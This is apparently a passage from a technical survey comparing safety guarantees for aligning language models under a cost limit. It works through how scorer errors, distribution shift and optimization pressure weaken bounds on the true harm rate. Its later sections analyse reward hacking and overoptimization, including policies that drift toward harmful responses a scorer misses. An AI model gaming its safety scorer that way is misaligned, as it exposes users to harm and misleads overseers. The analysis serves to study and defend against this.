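A limit on the average cost allows some very harmful responses if others have low costs. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) instead limits the cost of each response. Its system, InferenceGuard, controls which words the language model produces without changing the model's weights.

Each response starts with a safety budget d, which was 10 in the experiments. As the model writes, the system subtracts the cost of each new piece of text from the budget. In the theory, the next word also depends on the remaining budget. If the budget reaches zero, the penalty becomes infinite, however good the answer is.

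Ji and colleagues assume that costs are never negative, so the running total never falls, and a response that ends within its budget was within it at every earlier point. They call the assumption natural because safety violations normally incur a penalty.

Their theorem states that if an optimal policy for this problem exists and has a finite expected penalty, its responses stay within budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The proof is that if over-budget responses had any positive probability, their infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite, which contradicts the assumption. The premise is the difficult part, because someone has to find the optimal policy and a response within budget must exist for every prompt.

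In the experiments, InferenceGuard raised the share of responses within budget from 29.47% to 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and from 75.89% to 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which Dai and colleagues had trained for safety. These are large improvements, but the Alpaca-7B result is still well short of probability one.

This is because the program approximates the optimal policy. It generates 128 continuations of 32 word fragments each, keeps the best quarter and repeats this until the response is complete. It uses a large finite penalty instead of the infinite one. A small network, the critic, predicts from the language model's internal state whether a partial response will stay within budget, and its predictions can be wrong. If a round produces no acceptable continuation, the program tries once more, then continues even if the second attempt also fails. It can therefore return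 a response that it has calculated to be over budget.

InferenceGuard has no equivalent of "No Solution Found". Replacing every over-budget response with a fixed refusal would raise the measured rate to 100% for any language model, as long as the refusal stayed within budget. For Alpaca-7B, this would replace about 9% of responses to these prompts with refusals.

The same cost model guided the search and measured the result, so a rate of 100% means that the search always found a response that the cost model scored as within budget. If the test covered all 3,400 prompts in the test set, the true rate of responses that the cost model would score as over budget for Beaver-7B-v3 is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Useless text can also get a low cost score. One comparison method, which selected each word mainly for low cost, kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within budget, but its average reward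 was close to zero and the printed examples are barely coherent.

#### Negative costs in a budget that assumes there are none

These experiments use the cost model from Safe RLHF, whose scores can be positive or negative. InferenceGuard's reported average costs include −1.01 with Alpaca-7B and −2.94 with Beaver-7B-v3. Ji and colleagues describe no step that sets negative scores to zero or shifts the scale, so the experiments appear to break the assumption of non-negative costs.

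When costs can be negative, harmless text can offset the cost of earlier harmful text. Suppose a harmful passage costs 12 and the warnings after it cost −5. The total of 7 is within a budget of 10, although the response exceeded the budget before the warnings. A rule that rejected a response as soon as its running total passed 10 would still catch this case, and an infinite penalty at every step would still keep the final total within the limit. But the critic version of the program calculates the exact remaining budget only at the end and relies on predictions before that. The measured safety rate also uses the total, so it can't show whether later text offset a harmful passage.

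The budget is also on a different scale from the limits in the other methods. Alpaca-7B's own responses had an average cost of 1.33, yet only 29.47% kept their total within 10, so the total must add up many scores over the course of a response. A budget of 10 therefore can't be compared with a limit of 10 on a single score. Ji and colleagues do not check against human labels where harmful responses begin on this scale.

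The results show why the choice between an average and a per-response limit matters. With Alpaca-7B, one method sampled 500 responses and picked one by a fixed trade-off between reward and cost. Its average cost was −1.27, and 52.17% of its responses were within budget. InferenceGuard without the critic had a higher average cost, −0.63, but kept 88.14% of responses within budget.

### The fixed penalty in CS-RLHF

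Pandit and colleagues return to average cost but replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

average reward − λ · max(average cost − d, 0),

where d is the limit. The penalty applies only while the average cost is above the limit. The cost is the output of their harm classifier, a number between 0 and 1.

According to the theorem, if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy under this formula exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit exactly. The policy that respects the limit has no penalty, so the other can score as well only if its extra reward is at least as large as its penalty. When λ is large, even a small violation brings a penalty greater than any possible extra reward.

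The printed condition seems to be off by a factor of two. If rewards can be negative, the extra reward can be as large as 2R, so λ must be at least 2R/ε. For example, the theorem allows R = 10, ε = 0.1, d = 0 and λ = 100. Suppose a refusal has a reward of −10 and no cost, and a full answer has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.19. The full answer scores 10 − 19 = −9, which is higher than the refusal's −10, but it exceeds the limit by 0.19, more than the allowed ε. The condition is correct if rewards are never negative. Otherwise, doubling the minimum λ fixes it.

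More importantly, the theorem applies only to the exact best policy. Training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find that policy, and CS-RLHF has no held-out test that would detect a shortfall. Pandit and colleagues report that in practice they use a moderate λ chosen by experiment, and that the algorithm doesn't use R. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the policies they trained. It supports the form of the penalty, but evidence for those policies has to come from testing.

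The CS-RLHF paper criticises Safe RLHF for limiting cost only on average when jailbreaks call for protection in every instance. But the paper states that its own theorem also limits an average. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, its classifier scored 14 of the CS-RLHF policy's responses as unsafe, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. The same classifier was used to train the CS-RLHF policy. Human evaluators who compared answers to 1,172 prompts found a smaller advantage. They preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455, with 40 ties.

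### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

RAD, a 2026 method with the same first author as HC-RLHF, constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD's condition as distributional dominance, solved during training with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching one distribution to another.

In its simplest form, dominance requires that, for every cost threshold, the share of a policy's responses above the threshold is no larger than the reference's share. Suppose the reference has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 10 for four responses, and a new policy has costs of 0, 0, 0 and 12. The new policy's average is lower (3 against 4), but it fails the condition because a quarter of its responses have costs above 10 and none of the reference's do.

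A condition of this kind prevents a policy from making a few responses terrible in exchange for making many slightly better. But it only compares the policy with the reference, so if the reference often gives harmful answers, the policy can too and still satisfy the condition. The costs are also a cost model's scores, so a harmful response that the model scores low counts as low-cost at every threshold.

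### Guarantees that refer to human judgment

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) prove a bound on a cost defined by people's judgments rather than by a model. They assume that every response has an unknown true cost c, and that a person asked whether the response is unsafe says yes with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−c)). The Safe RLHF cost model uses the same link between cost and probability.

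The algorithm trains a policy, samples responses from it, has several people label each response and uses the labels to estimate the policy's average cost. It then raises or lowers the multiplier and trains again. At the end it returns one of the successive policies at random, so a theorem about their average applies to the returned policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average human-defined cost of that policy exceeds zero by no more than an error term. The error shrinks with more rounds, more labels and preference data that cover more of the possible responses.

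The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that some policy has an average cost clearly below zero, and that training finds the optimum in each round. Each response also needs enough labels to include at least one disagreement, because the formula gives an infinite cost when the labels are unanimous. The error term includes the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments, there are more than 10^450 possible responses of 100 fragments, so the theorem shows whether the error rises or falls with more data but gives no usable figure for a real language model.

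The experiments drop the human labels because collecting them during training is expensive. One version keeps the multiplier fixed, and another uses the Safe RLHF cost model to adjust it. The policies performed well compared with other methods, but the theorem about human-defined cost does not apply to them.

Conformal risk control is a general statistical method that needs much weaker assumptions. It starts from a finished system with an adjustable setting and chooses the setting on labelled data. For a chatbot, the setting could be the score above which a harm classifier blocks a response and shows a refusal instead. The method works as follows:

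1. The developer collects n calibration prompts, has the policy answer them and has people label each response as harmful or harmless.
2. For each possible cutoff, the developer counts the harmful responses that would get past the classifier. A stricter cutoff can only reduce this count.
3. The developer picks the most permissive cutoff at which (count + 1) / (n + 1) is at most the chosen limit α.

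The expected share of new prompts for which the user sees a harmful response is then at most α. With 999 calibration prompts and a limit of 5%, harmful responses may get through on at most 49 of those prompts.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the response to the next, unlabelled prompt as harmful. If the label were known, the developer could choose the most permissive cutoff at which all n + 1 cases together met the limit. Each of the n + 1 prompts was equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new prompt's response was harmful and got through would be at most α. Counting the unknown response as harmful makes the actual cutoff at least as strict, so the chance can't be higher.

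The guarantee does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. A poor classifier has to block many harmless responses to keep harmful ones within the limit, which makes the system less helpful. The guarantee applies to human-judged harm because human labels define the losses in the calibration set. If a developer replaced those labels with a judge's verdicts, the same calculation would limit only the responses that the judge classifies as harmful.

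The method requires that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts and that the policy stay the same. The limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a cutoff with a true rate above α. HC-RLHF's kind of guarantee is stronger in this respect because it comes with a stated chance of error for each run.

### The case for a guarantee relative to a scorer

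A guarantee stated in terms of a cost model is still useful because, without a held-out test, a developer who measures an average cost of −0.1 for a policy can't tell whether the true average is below zero or the result is due to chance. Chittepu and colleagues point out that Safe RLHF offers no reliable way to know in advance whether a given limit or amount of data will produce a policy that meets the limit.

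A developer can also replace the scorer. Ji and colleagues state that their method works with many kinds of safety signal, including human feedback and pre-trained models, and the proof for HC-RLHF holds for any fixed scoring function. When a better cost model appears, a developer can rescore the same held-out responses and repeat the t-test without retraining the policy. People could also label the responses, and the test would then bound the true harm rate. At Lambert's prices, 4,000 labels would cost $4,000 to $40,000 or more. The repeated test is valid only if the new scorer was not trained on those responses and the developer doesn't try several scorers and report the most favourable result.

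This argument is sound, but it concerns sampling error, which was already small. With 4,000 responses, the allowance for it is about 2% of a standard deviation. Scorer errors can be far larger. In one test by Pandit and colleagues, their cost model missed at least a quarter of the harmful responses.

The table sets out the terms of each guarantee.

| Method | What the limit applies to | Prompts | Scorer | Main assumptions |
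|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost, with no stated probability | Training prompts | Cost model trained on rankings and safety labels | Training reaches the limit |
| LARA | Average cost of complete responses | Same source as the calibration prompts | Any fixed cost model with bounded scores | Some policy is strictly below the limit; the sampler matches the ideal policy |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost; each run has at most a δ chance of returning a policy above the limit | Same source as the held-out prompts | Cost model trained on rankings alone | Independent draws; the average score follows a bell curve |
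| InferenceGuard | Total cost of each response, with probability one | Prompts for which a response within budget exists | Safe RLHF cost model | No negative costs; the system finds the exact optimum |
| CS-RLHF | Average classifier score, up to an excess of ε | Training prompts | Harm classifier | Training finds the exact optimum; bounded rewards; a large enough penalty |
| RAD | Whole distribution of costs | Training prompts | Cost model | Training satisfies the dominance condition |
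| Primal-dual DPO | Average human-defined cost, up to an error term, with probability 1 − δ | Training prompts | Human labels in the theorem; a cost model or a fixed multiplier in the experiments | Bradley–Terry choices; broad preference data; exact optimum in each round |
| Conformal risk control | Expected share of prompts that lead to a harmful response | Same source as the calibration prompts | Human labels, if they define the calibration losses | Unchanged policy; stricter settings never increase the loss |

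## When a bound on the score is also a bound on harm

Most published guarantees bound an average score, but users are more likely to care about the true harm rate θ, the share of a policy's responses that people would judge harmful. To bound θ, a developer has to convert the bound on the average into a bound on the share of flagged responses, then allow for the harmful responses that the scorer misses. The scorer's error rates must also hold for the policy and prompts in question. Textbook inequalities are enough for most of this. A few papers on constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward while keeping a cost within a limit, add results about costs learned from human labels.

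### From an average cost to a share of responses

Suppose 95 of 100 responses have a cost of −3 and the other five have a cost of +20. The average is −1.85, so the policy meets a limit of zero on average cost even though five responses are far above zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation", because very safe responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others.

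When Peng and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, the average cost fell to −6.92, but 23% of the responses still had a cost above zero. In another experiment, they started with a policy whose average cost was below zero, although nearly half of its responses had a cost above zero. Training it further with a limit on the average cost did not make it safer, presumably because it already met the limit.

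An average does limit the share of high-cost responses if costs have a known floor. Let μ be the average cost and suppose that no cost is below −B. Adding B to every cost makes them all non-negative, with an average of μ + B. Markov's inequality states that the share of non-negative values at or above some level is at most their average divided by that level. Taking B as the level gives

share of responses with a cost of at least 0 ≤ (μ + B) / B.

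With a floor of −20 and an average of −4, the share of responses scoring 0 or higher is at most 16/20, or 80%. A policy reaches this limit if 80% of its responses score 0 and 20% score −20. If the average is only known to be at most zero, the limit is 100%, so every response could score 0 or higher. Guaranteeing a share of at most 5% would require an average of −19 or lower. Without a floor, no average is low enough to guarantee this. For example, one response at −1,000 and 99 at +5 average about −5, even though 99% of the responses score above zero.

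If the mean cost μ is negative and the standard deviation σ is known, Cantelli's inequality limits the share of responses with costs at or above zero to at most σ² / (σ² + μ²). This bound applies to the stricter limit HC-RLHF uses in training, which requires the mean to be K standard deviations below the threshold. At the value of K estimated earlier, 0.97, a policy that meets this limit could still have up to 52% of its responses at or above zero, or at most 17% if the costs are normally distributed. Guaranteeing a share of at most 5% for any distribution requires a K of about 4.4.

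If scores can't be negative, a bound on their average also limits how often they are high. The cost model of Pandit and colleagues gives scores between 0 and 1 and flags a response at 0.5. By Markov's inequality, if the average score is 0.01, the model flags at most 2% of responses.

Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a very safe response with a negative cost counts as zero and can't offset a harmful one. During training, responses with a cost of zero or less are scored only on helpfulness, while the others also incur a penalty that never decreases. They prove that, with no upper limit on the penalty, this is equivalent to requiring every response to have a cost of at most zero. Their program caps the penalty, and some responses still exceed zero. For Llama3.2-3B, 91.46% of responses had a cost of at most zero, compared with 76.74% for Safe RLHF. For Alpaca-7B,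 the shares were 96.08% and 90.58%.

A developer can also test the share of flagged responses, p, directly, without changing the training. The held-out test of Chittepu and colleagues can score each flagged response 1 and every other response 0, so that the average score is p. If the scorer flags 25 of 4,000 responses, the upper limit on p at 90% confidence is about 0.8%.

### From the flagged rate to the true harm rate

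The scorer flags a share s of the harmful responses (its sensitivity) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). The flagged rate is therefore

p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

The second term can't be negative, so p is at least sθ, and therefore

θ ≤ p / s.

In the earlier table of 100 responses, p was 17% and s was 80%, so θ could be at most 21%. The actual value was 10%. False positives make the limit looser but never invalid, whereas missed harmful responses raise the possible harm rate directly:

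| Flagged rate | Sensitivity | Highest possible true harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% |

If nothing is known about the sensitivity s, even a flagged rate p of zero is compatible with any harm rate. In practice both p and s are estimates, so a developer needs an upper limit on p and a lower limit on s. If each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, there is at least a 90% chance that both are right.

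The sensitivity must also be the scorer's sensitivity on this policy's own responses. Suppose 1,000 of a policy's 10,000 responses are harmful, 800 of them blatantly and 200 subtly. The scorer catches 95% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 800 in all, so its sensitivity is 80%. Training then replaces the blatant responses with harmless ones. If the scorer has no false positives, it now flags 40 responses, or 0.4%. Dividing by the old sensitivity gives a harm rate of 0.5%, but the true rate is 2%, because the unchanged scorer has a sensitivity of only 20% on the new responses.

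### From one policy to another

Developers often check a scorer on an earlier policy's responses or on a public dataset. Its errors can grow on a new policy, by an amount that depends on how much the new policy's responses differ from the ones checked. The relevant error is the miss rate, the share of all responses that are harmful but not flagged. Every harmful response is either flagged or missed, so the share of harmful responses, θ, is at most p plus the miss rate.

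The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of responses. If one policy refuses 50% of the time and another 90%, the distance is at least 40 percentage points. Missed harmful responses are also such a set, so the new policy's miss rate is at most the old policy's miss rate plus the distance.

Nobody can calculate this distance exactly for a language model, because there are too many possible responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier to estimate. For each response y that the trained policy π gives to a prompt x, it compares the probability under π with the probability under the reference policy π₀, usually the model before reinforcement learning:

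KL = average over π's responses of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

It is zero if the policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that π₀ rarely gave. Pinsker's inequality, another textbook result, links it to the total variation distance:

distance ≤ √(KL / 2).

For a policy that only chooses between a refusal and one fixed answer, raising the refusal rate from 50% to 90% gives a KL divergence of 0.37. The inequality then bounds the distance at 43 percentage points, close to the actual 40. The table applies the inequality to a scorer with a miss rate of 2% on the reference policy.

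| KL divergence | Largest increase in the miss rate | Limit on the new miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 12% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 24% |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 52% |
| 2 or more | 100 points | None |

The more refined Bretagnolle-Huber inequality limits the increase to less than 100 points at any finite KL divergence, but at a divergence of 2 it still allows an increase of 93 points.

The same reasoning applies to an average cost. If a cost model's error on a single response is at most M, then its average error on the new policy is at most the old average error plus M times the distance between the policies. If the true and estimated costs both lie between −20 and 20, M is 40. Even a distance of 10 percentage points could then add 4 to the average error, which is large when the limit on average cost is zero.

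#### How far preference training moves a policy

The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its word fragments, as Peng and colleagues' estimate shows. In a response of 200 fragments, an average contribution of 0.01 per fragment adds up to 2, and keeping the total at 0.02 would require an average of 0.0001.

Published safety results also give a minimum distance between the policies before and after training. The cost model that Peng and colleagues used gave a cost of at most zero to 43.99% of Alpaca-7B's responses before Safe RLHF and 90.58% afterward. The total variation distance between the two policies on these prompts is therefore at least about 47 points, apart from sampling error, and the KL divergence is at least 0.49. The true values are probably much higher, because they also include every change in wording and length. If a scorer has a miss rate of 2% on Alpaca-7B, this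 method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 49% after training. Training that makes an unsafe policy safe must change a large share of its responses, so the bound is least useful when safety training succeeds.

Developers try to keep the policy near the reference. Chittepu and colleagues first set a ceiling on the KL divergence in their training problem, then replace it with a penalty of β times the divergence. After the penalty is subtracted, the best policy must score at least as well as the reference, which has zero divergence and so no penalty. The best policy's divergence is therefore at most its gain in score before the penalty, divided by β. With a gain of 2 and a β of 0.1, the limit is 20. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.02 with the same gain, β would have to be 100.

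#### Limits on the likelihood ratio

If no response is more than L times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the miss rate can grow by at most a factor of L. With L = 2, a miss rate of 2% can rise to at most 4%.

Best-of-n sampling meets this condition. The system draws n responses from an unchanged model and shows the one with the best score. A response can be shown only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw, so L is n. Choosing the better of two responses can therefore at most double the miss rate, for example from 2% to 4%. The total variation distance in this case can be as large as 25 percentage points, so a bound based on it would allow a miss rate of 27%. The factor n is also of little use when n is large. Ji and colleagues tested a method that chose from 500 responses. To guarantee a miss rate of at most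 5% after such a choice, the original rate would have to be at most 0.01%.

Reinforcement learning has no such natural ceiling. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the weight on the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. Du and colleagues use this formula to derive their method. If rewards differ by at most 4 and β is 0.1, L could be as large as e^40, or about 2 × 10^17, so a harmful response too rare to be seen from the reference policy can become common.

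All these limits describe the worst case, in which the policy change moves as much probability as possible onto the scorer's mistakes. A change unrelated to those mistakes would leave the miss rate near 2%, but developers can't assume the change is unrelated when they train a policy for low scores.

### A change of prompts

The same inequalities apply when the policy stays fixed and the prompts change. The harm rate in deployment is at most the rate in testing plus the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions. If no kind of prompt is more than L times as common in deployment as in testing, the harm rate in deployment is also at most L times the rate in testing.

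In the earlier example, dangerous requests rose from 1% of prompts in testing to 5% in deployment, and the harm rate rose from 0.2% to 1%. Multiplying the 0.2% by L = 5 gives a limit of 1%, which equals the actual rate in deployment. Adding the distance between the two sets of prompts, 4 points, gives a limit of 4.2%. The likelihood ratio gives a better limit here because harm was rare in testing.

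A new jailbreak may not resemble any test prompt, in which case its likelihood ratio is infinite. The total variation distance still gives a limit if such prompts are rare. But a determined attacker can send only jailbreaks like these, and the average over ordinary users' prompts gives no protection against that attacker.

When the policy and the prompts both change, the factors L for the two changes multiply. If dangerous prompts become five times as common and the new policy makes some responses twice as likely, the miss rate can grow tenfold. If the changes are measured by total variation distance instead, the two distances add.

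Peng and colleagues' cost model scored 90.58% of responses from the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B as safe, while GPT-4 rated only 51.16% safe on a test made up mainly of other prompts. SACPO, a method that trains on preferences without reinforcement learning, scored lower than Safe RLHF with the cost model (80.72%) but higher with GPT-4 (59.50%). These figures can't separate the effect of the scorer from that of the prompts.

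### What constrained reinforcement learning has proved about learned costs

Much of the research on constrained reinforcement learning concerns robots and assumes the cost function is known. Even then, a limit on average cost is hard to enforce. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, reports results from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The multiplier method that Safe RLHF also uses kept costs within the limit more consistently than Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm with a stronger theoretical basis. The survey notes that neither method guarantees the safety of an individual run.

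#### Costs that err on the safe side

A bound on a learned cost is also a bound on the true cost if the learned cost is never lower than the true one. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, prove that one method of learning the cost from an evaluator's labels meets this condition. The evaluator watches a run of a robot or car, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe moment. Every moment in a segment gets that segment's label. A classifier then treats a situation as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

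An unsafe situation never occurs in a segment labelled safe, so the classifier always labels it unsafe. It may also label a safe situation unsafe if that situation often occurs close to an unsafe one. All its errors are therefore false positives, and the learned cost of any policy is at least as high as its true cost. A policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets the limit on the true cost. In the terms used above, s is 100%, and θ ≤ p/s becomes θ ≤ p.

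The proof assumes that each situation is either safe or unsafe, that the labels cover every situation, that the evaluator never overlooks an unsafe moment and that the classifier is optimal. In the experiments, a script with access to the true cost function supplied the labels, so the evaluator made no mistakes. The policies still sometimes exceeded the cost limit. In the Car Goal task, their average true cost was 41.25, against a limit of 40. The best run of a policy trained on the true cost function also exceeded the limit, at 41.67, so the excess may be due to the policy training rather than the learned cost function.

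Overestimated costs also make a policy too cautious. Chirra and colleagues compensated by raising the limit by a constant, which improved performance in the Car Circle task. The guarantee still holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, whose size nobody knows in advance. For a language model, the equivalent of overestimating costs is using a scorer strict enough to flag every harmful response, which also blocks many harmless ones.

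Chirra and colleagues kept collecting labels during training, mainly for runs that contained new situations, where the classifier was less accurate. They suggest that this tends to correct underestimated costs, because the policy moves into situations where costs are underestimated and the evaluator then labels them. Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF keep the cost model fixed during reinforcement learning, so a policy can move towards responses with underestimated costs and the scores stay uncorrected. Safe RLHF does train a new cost model between rounds, which allows some correction.

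#### A margin for error

A stricter limit on a risk score can make up for errors in the score if the size of those errors has a known bound. *Safety Game* (2025) proves this for a method that chooses among a language model's answers while limiting the average difference between two risk scores. If each score is within ε of the true risk, the estimated difference is off by at most 2ε, so tightening the limit by 2ε keeps the true difference within the original limit. If the assumption about ε holds with 95% probability, so does this guarantee.

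If the scorer's error on any response is at most ε, keeping the measured average cost at least ε below the limit keeps the true average cost within the limit. A useful ε is hard to find, because a single confident mistake, such as a 0-to-1 classifier scoring a harmful answer at 0.02 instead of 1, makes the maximum error almost as large as the whole scale. A weaker assumption is also enough, because the true average cost is at most the measured average plus the average amount by which the scorer underestimates the cost. A few large errors are therefore acceptable if the average underestimate on this policy's responses is known.

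#### Costs learned from comparisons

The error term in Du and colleagues' theorem about human-defined cost depends on the coverage of the preference data and on a factor that grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible cost. This factor is about 22,000 when the largest possible cost is 10. When one response is far more harmful than another, nearly everyone ranks them the same way, so the rankings provide little information about the size of the gap.

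A second version of the algorithm collects new comparisons during training and encourages the policy to try responses that the data rarely cover. Its theorem no longer depends on the coverage of the original data, but there are so many possible responses that the error term is still too large to be useful. Du and colleagues also compare earlier theorems. One by Huang and colleagues (2024) assumes that the optimal policy meets the limit under the cost model in use, which is hard to verify. The error term in another, by Wachi and colleagues (2024), can be arbitrarily large if the developer chooses the wrong multiplier.

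### Sufficient conditions

A limit on a scorer's output is also a limit on the true harm rate in deployment if all of the following conditions hold:

1. The test limits the flagged rate p, with a stated chance of error, on random prompts that played no part in training. A limit on an average score is enough only if a known floor on the scores turns it into a useful limit on p.
2. There is a limit on what the scorer misses for this policy.
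   - If people have labelled a random sample of the policy's own responses, including unflagged ones, and the sample gives a lower limit on s, then θ ≤ p/s.
   - If the scorer never misses a harmful response, then θ ≤ p.
   - If the scorer has a miss rate of at most ε on another policy, and no response is more than L times as likely under the new one, then θ ≤ p + Lε. With a total variation distance of d instead, θ ≤ p + ε + d.
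3. Prompts in deployment come from the same source as the test prompts. If they don't, the limit on θ must be multiplied by the largest likelihood ratio between the two sources or increased by their total variation distance.
4. The policy stays as tested, including its instructions, its sampling settings and any filters.
5. The people who label the responses apply the definition of harm that the guarantee is supposed to cover.

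## What training against a scorer does to its errors

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. A scorer flags 90 of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, and the developer discards everything flagged. Of the remaining 910 responses, 10 are harmful, so the true harm rate has fallen from 10% to 1.1%. The flagged rate is now zero, and so is the scorer's sensitivity, because the only harmful responses left are those it missed. Dividing the flagged rate by the old sensitivity of 90% also gives zero, so the same scorer can't be used to measure the harm that remains after filtering.

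Filtering leaves the number of missed responses at 10. Training can raise or lower that number, because it makes some responses more common, including some that the original policy hardly ever gave, and others rarer.

### What the theory permits

In the mildest case, a score is true quality plus random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyze this case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, assuming that quality and noise are independent and both follow bell curves. If the two vary equally, a response that scores four points above average is on average only two points better. Choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality, but by less than the score increases. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the errors follow some other pattern.

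One such pattern is a proxy that leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with limited resources, several attributes that people value, and a proxy that covers only some of those attributes. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on it could have raised the proxy instead. By the paper's main theorem, the result becomes arbitrarily bad under two conditions. The first, compactness, means roughly that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

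In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. In his example, total value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither x nor y can be negative, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Maximizing x leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at 3 and 3, with a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at 2 and 2, with a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't by itself explain the loss. It also excludes every measure of value that has a floor, although proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's alternative condition is that some attribute omitted from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If this holds, optimizing the proxy eventually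 makes things worse than doing nothing. Neither analysis shows how soon this happens.

The model only partly fits safety scorers. A scorer trained on 14 categories of harm omits harms outside them, but a refusal reduces those harms too, so lowering the harm score need not increase them. The pressure toward omitted harms comes mainly from the reward for helpfulness, when a harmful answer that the scorer does not detect is also the more helpful one.

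Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a much stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks one policy above another that is truly better. They prove that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally.

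Suppose a policy earns the same true reward as a mixture that uses the best policy 60% of the time and the worst policy otherwise, but the same proxy reward as a mixture that uses the best policy 80% of the time. A 70% mixture then has a higher true reward than this policy but a lower proxy reward, so ranking by proxy reward puts the worse of the two first. A proxy avoids such cases only if every policy matches the same mixture on both rewards.

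Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy reward doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, but it may not be the one a developer has trained. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They recommend validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

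*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. The filter at the start of this section does not count as reward hacking under this definition, because it removed 90% of the harmful responses. But the other 10% remain, so a flagged rate of zero would not mean zero harm. A safety guarantee can therefore fail even when training makes a policy safer.

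Fluri and colleagues call it an "error-regret mismatch" when a learned reward has a low average error but still permits a bad optimized policy. The average depends on which responses the developer tests. Suppose a scorer errs only on harmful answers in one unusual format, which make up one in 10,000 of the original policy's responses. The scorer is 99.99% accurate on that policy's responses, but a policy that gave only harmful answers in that format would get a perfect score. The likelihood ratios in the previous section allow a shift of that size even with a KL penalty. This kind of result requires harmful responses to be rare enough in the test data that they barely affect the average. A low average error can't rule out a harmful policy like this one, though training may not find it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise treats a gap between proxy and target as something to measure,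 because more optimization does not always produce one.

### Overoptimization experiments

Measuring the gap takes so many labels that collecting them from people would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. This "gold" reward model, which had six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model to score the results. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

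They fitted curves to this pattern. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score changes by

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on choices among up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed or softened the decline. A larger policy started from a better score and gained less, but overoptimized about as much.

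These experiments measure general quality, and their gold standard is itself a model, so they provide little evidence of how quickly human-judged harm would diverge from a cost score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts are the standard.

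Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Moving the policy beyond a divergence of about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. More data raises this limit slowly, since doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7. Where data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain would take the fourth power of the original number, or a trillion comparisons instead of a thousand. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.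 However, the formula describes average quality, not the share of harmful responses.

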